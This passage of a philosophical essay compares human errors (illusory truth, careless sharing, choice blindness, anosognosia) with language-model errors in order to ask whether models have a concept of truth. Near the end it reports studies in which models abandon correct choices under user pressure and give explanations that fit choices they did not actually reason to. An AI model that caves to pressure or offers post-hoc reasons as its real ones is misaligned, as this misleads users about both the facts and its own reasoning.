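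Someone who calls Maria's claim true breaks Horwich's rule and would fail a strict test of the thin concept, but is unlikely to keep pushing at the museum's locked door. They may mean only that Maria spoke honestly and had good reasons. A tester who finds the same inconsistency in a language model should consider similarly harmless explanations before concluding that the model has no concept of truth.

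### Falsehoods that sound familiar

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, even when the repetition gives them no new evidence, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements and then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the larger effects that small studies tend to report. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month, with average ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

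People find a statement more believable after repetition, and the usual explanation is that they process a familiar statement more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth. Repetition can make a claim such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" more believable even to people who know better, which researchers long assumed could not happen. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition raised the truth ratings of statements about things participants already knew. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the same effect for sceptical claims among people who accept climate science.

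To explain their result, Fazio and colleagues proposed that the feeling of ease comes first, and that people search their memory only when a statement doesn't feel easy. Let F be the probability that someone goes by the feeling, K the probability that they retrieve the relevant knowledge when they search, and G the probability that they guess "true" when neither helps. The probability that they call a false statement true is then

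F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

If people instead search their memory first and go by the feeling only when they find nothing, the probability is

(1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.3. Wrong answers then rise from 24 to 33.5 per cent if the feeling comes first, but only from 6 to 6.5 per cent if knowledge comes first. Statements that people firmly know to be false are therefore the best way to tell the two accounts apart.

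*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) applied revised versions of both accounts to seven earlier data sets and found that they did about equally well. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and blatant ones. The standardised effect of repetition was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for blatant ones, and only the account that puts knowledge first fitted the answers. In a second experiment, participants saw a hint before each statement, such as the fact that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made them much better at telling true from false but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Knowledge probably protects people from this effect better than the 2015 result suggested, though not completely.

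The clearest sign that people have the concept of truth but neglect it is that the illusory truth effect shrinks when they are asked to judge whether statements are true. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.47 when participants had only read or heard the statements the first time. It was 0.10, not reliably different from zero, when they had judged the statements' truth on first exposure. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) had already described this protection in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, and it appears to wear off after about two days. Merely warning participants that some statements might be false made no measurable difference.

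The experiments show that familiarity influences judgments of truth. This is much weaker than showing that people believe whatever they hear often enough. A participant whose rating moves from "certainly false" to "probably false" after encountering a claim twice has not come to believe it.

### Sharing without checking

People can fail to consider whether a claim is true, even when they would judge it correctly if asked. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, showed participants true and false headlines about the pandemic. Participants distinguished true headlines from false ones far less when deciding what they would share than when judging accuracy. In a second study, some participants first rated the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19. This nearly tripled the difference between their willingness to share true headlines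 and their willingness to share false ones.

In 2021 Pennycook and other colleagues tried a similar prompt on Twitter. They messaged more than 5,000 users who had shared links to the websites Breitbart or Infowars, asking each to judge the accuracy of one headline. Afterwards, the users shared news from somewhat more reliable sources.

The prompt tells people nothing about the headlines they see later, so it can help only if they already have some ability to judge them. Its effect also helps to explain why people share falsehoods. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* contrasts people who forget to consider accuracy with people who knowingly spread false stories to provoke others or cause chaos. A reminder about accuracy should help the first group and make little difference to the second. The experiments suggest that many sharers simply forget to consider accuracy, which makes them more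 like Frankfurt's bluffing student than like liars.

Researchers dispute how much the prompt helps. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the second COVID-19 study with 701 people and found no effect. After adding another 882, they found a small one. The standardised difference between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 with the prompt and 0.10 without it. The researchers who developed the method defend it in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*. Even if the effect replicates, as they argue, one question about accuracy evidently doesn't make careless readers careful.

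Some people who share falsehoods have thought about accuracy and reached the wrong answer. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers judged whether debunked claims were true and said whether they would share them. They were more willing to share a claim when they had misjudged it as true. These readers were applying the concept of truth badly, and reminding them to apply it would not have been enough to correct them.

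### Defending a choice one did not make

People can be wrong about what they themselves have just done, as well as about the outside world. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when everything they said afterwards was counted.

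Many participants justified the choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original, such as the woman's smile when the substituted face was solemn. On average, participants explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports a similar effect with moral opinions, using a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and people often argued for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

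Later work gives reason to doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants notice a swap and keep quiet. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, 30 times, and swapped the result eight times. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out most of the others from memory, bringing the total to 92 per cent. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, which can be a sign of surprise. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

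When the faces were black and white, as in many earlier studies, 23 participants left about a quarter of the swaps unreported both at the time and afterwards, so some real failures to notice remain. But several people who did not report a swap said they had assumed they pressed the wrong key. They had the idea of a mistake and wrongly applied it to themselves.

The invented reasons also weaken Quattrociocchi's comparison of the justifications that people and models wrote for their credibility ratings. If people can justify a choice they never made as fluently as a real one, their justifications are a poor guide to how they choose. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model's explanations also fitted its choice when a random draw had settled that choice and the result was in the model's context. An explanation that fits a choice therefore doesn't establish that the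 stated reason produced it.

### Denying a paralysis

Some people who cannot move an arm or a leg after a stroke insist that nothing is wrong with it. Neurologists call this unawareness anosognosia. *The neurological implications of metacognition* estimates that it occurs in 10 to 18 per cent of patients with weakness on one side of the body soon after a stroke. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that when an examiner points out that an arm isn't moving, patients often blame an ailment they have or once had.

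Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, studied 26 stroke patients who were paralysed on the left side, 11 of whom were unaware of their paralysis. Each patient estimated how well they could perform an everyday two-handed action, tried it, estimated how well they had done, and then estimated how well they would do it in future. The researchers sometimes placed the objects on the patient's right and sometimes on the left, which many such patients tend to ignore. The results suggest that unaware patients can register that an attempt has failed despite this inattention, but that the inattention affects how far they use the failure to revise what they expect of themselves.

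The unaware patients did not differ significantly from the others on general tests of memory and thinking, though the groups were small. It seems likely that they still had the concept of a mistake, but that brain damage prevented them from applying it fully to their own paralysis. This failure is more serious than sharing a false headline, because pointing out the error may not help. It also shows that someone can register a single error without revising the general belief that produced it.

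### One standard for people and models

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English. Similarly, someone who shares a false headline without thinking may still have the concept of truth, and usually shows it by recognising the falsehood when asked. Even frequent failures therefore don't prove the retort's strongest claim, that people lack the concept.

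The parity argument is that evidence which would not count against a person having a concept should not count against a model having it either. If a person can invent reasons, give in to pressure or overlook an error until someone mentions it, and still have the concept of a mistake, then a model that does these things may have it too.

Such excuses need a limit, or no failure could ever count as evidence that something lacks a concept. One reasonable test is whether the failure largely disappears after a change that gives no information about the right answer. Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first encounter it passes this test, since the question doesn't tell them the answer. Similarly, adding "Wait" helped assistant models recover from planted errors, and a reminder to answer the question asked helped them recognise users' false beliefs, although the right answer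 in that experiment was always yes. If asking people about truth reveals a competence they already had, the results with "Wait" are at least some evidence that models have one too.

A defender of the popular argument can reply that we have many other reasons to credit people with the concept. People apologise for misleading one another, withdraw accusations and plan surprises, and a prompt merely reminds them of what they know. For a model, the improvement after the prompt may be a large part of the evidence, and the model may have learned only that corrections tend to follow "Wait". This reply has some force, though the corrected answers had to be right for the model to improve. It is also compatible with judging people and models by the same standard, which can give different verdicts if there is more evidence in one case than in the other.

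Judging people and machines by one standard also requires testing them under comparable conditions, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) illustrates how much the conditions matter. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies and secretly swapped their choice on four trials each. They failed to report 91 per cent of the swaps. He then had 15 language models make similar choices and calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply. Nine of the models accepted this in no more than 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six did so in 4 to 33 per cent.

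The models seem far better at this than people, but their earlier answers were still in the conversation, whereas the participants had to rely on memory. In another version, Wu limited each model's first answer to a label without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim in 51.7 per cent of trials instead of 1.5, although six models still objected almost every time. Most of the models also gave in easily to pressure. When the user stated their choice correctly but pressed them to abandon it, the median model did so 91 per cent of the time. Evidently a model can have an accurate record of its choice and still not stick to it. That is a fault, but people do much the same when they privately remember their choice and go along with the experimenter.

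Models can also stick with their own earlier answers, much as people tend to favour options they think they chose. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to a different model, this tendency vanished, and the model changed its answer about a third of the time whether or not the earlier one was visible. Neither sticking with an answer nor giving way shows that a model has no concept of error, unless it shows the same about people.

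Parity therefore refutes a common argument for premise 2, that a model has no concept of truth because it invents a birthday or apologizes needlessly, but it does not refute premise 2 itself. Two students can give the same wrong answer in an exam, one because she was careless and the other because she never learned the subject. An examiner would have to ask further questions to tell them apart, and the same is true of a person and a model that make the same mistake.

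The research on repetition, sharing and choice blindness also gives no reason to doubt premise 4 for most adults, or the forum contributor's claim that people at least know that deceit exists. Participants in these experiments generally understand the trick once somebody explains it.

### Differences that remain

Even when a person and a model make the same error, a correction usually lasts longer in the person. Maria will probably remember next month that the museum closes on Mondays, whereas a user's correction of a model usually lasts only for the conversation. This is a difference of degree, since people forget corrections too, and stroke patients who are unaware of their impairments may not carry the lesson of one failed attempt over to the next. Having the concept of error also doesn't require lasting memory. A man with severe amnesia who realises at noon that he has the date wrong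 understands at that moment that he was mistaken, even if he has forgotten it by evening.

People also have something to lose when they are wrong. Maria wasted a journey and embarrassed herself in front of a friend, whereas a model that gives the wrong opening hours wastes only the user's time. Haugeland would count this as a deep difference. But in the experiments, higher stakes did little to make people more careful. Ye and colleagues note that the illusory truth effect persists even when researchers reward accuracy, and Grassi and colleagues found that the chance of winning a shopping coupon did not make participants report more swaps. These rewards were small, and the risk of losing a job or a friend might have more effect. Stakes could also matter more for how people acquire the concept than for whether they apply it to a particular claim, since a child who is wrong about a hot stove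 learns something that a quiz would not teach.

For the popular argument, the most important difference between people and models is access to the world. On many subjects people are no better placed than a model. Hardly anyone has measured the oceans, and someone who doubts that the Atlantic is the largest will look it up, relying on what other people have written. But people can settle many everyday questions for themselves, by trying a door or looking in a pocket, and what they find doesn't depend on what anyone has said. A base model has no comparable way to check. A model with tools can make some independent checks, but it may not do so unless its training or instructions lead it to.
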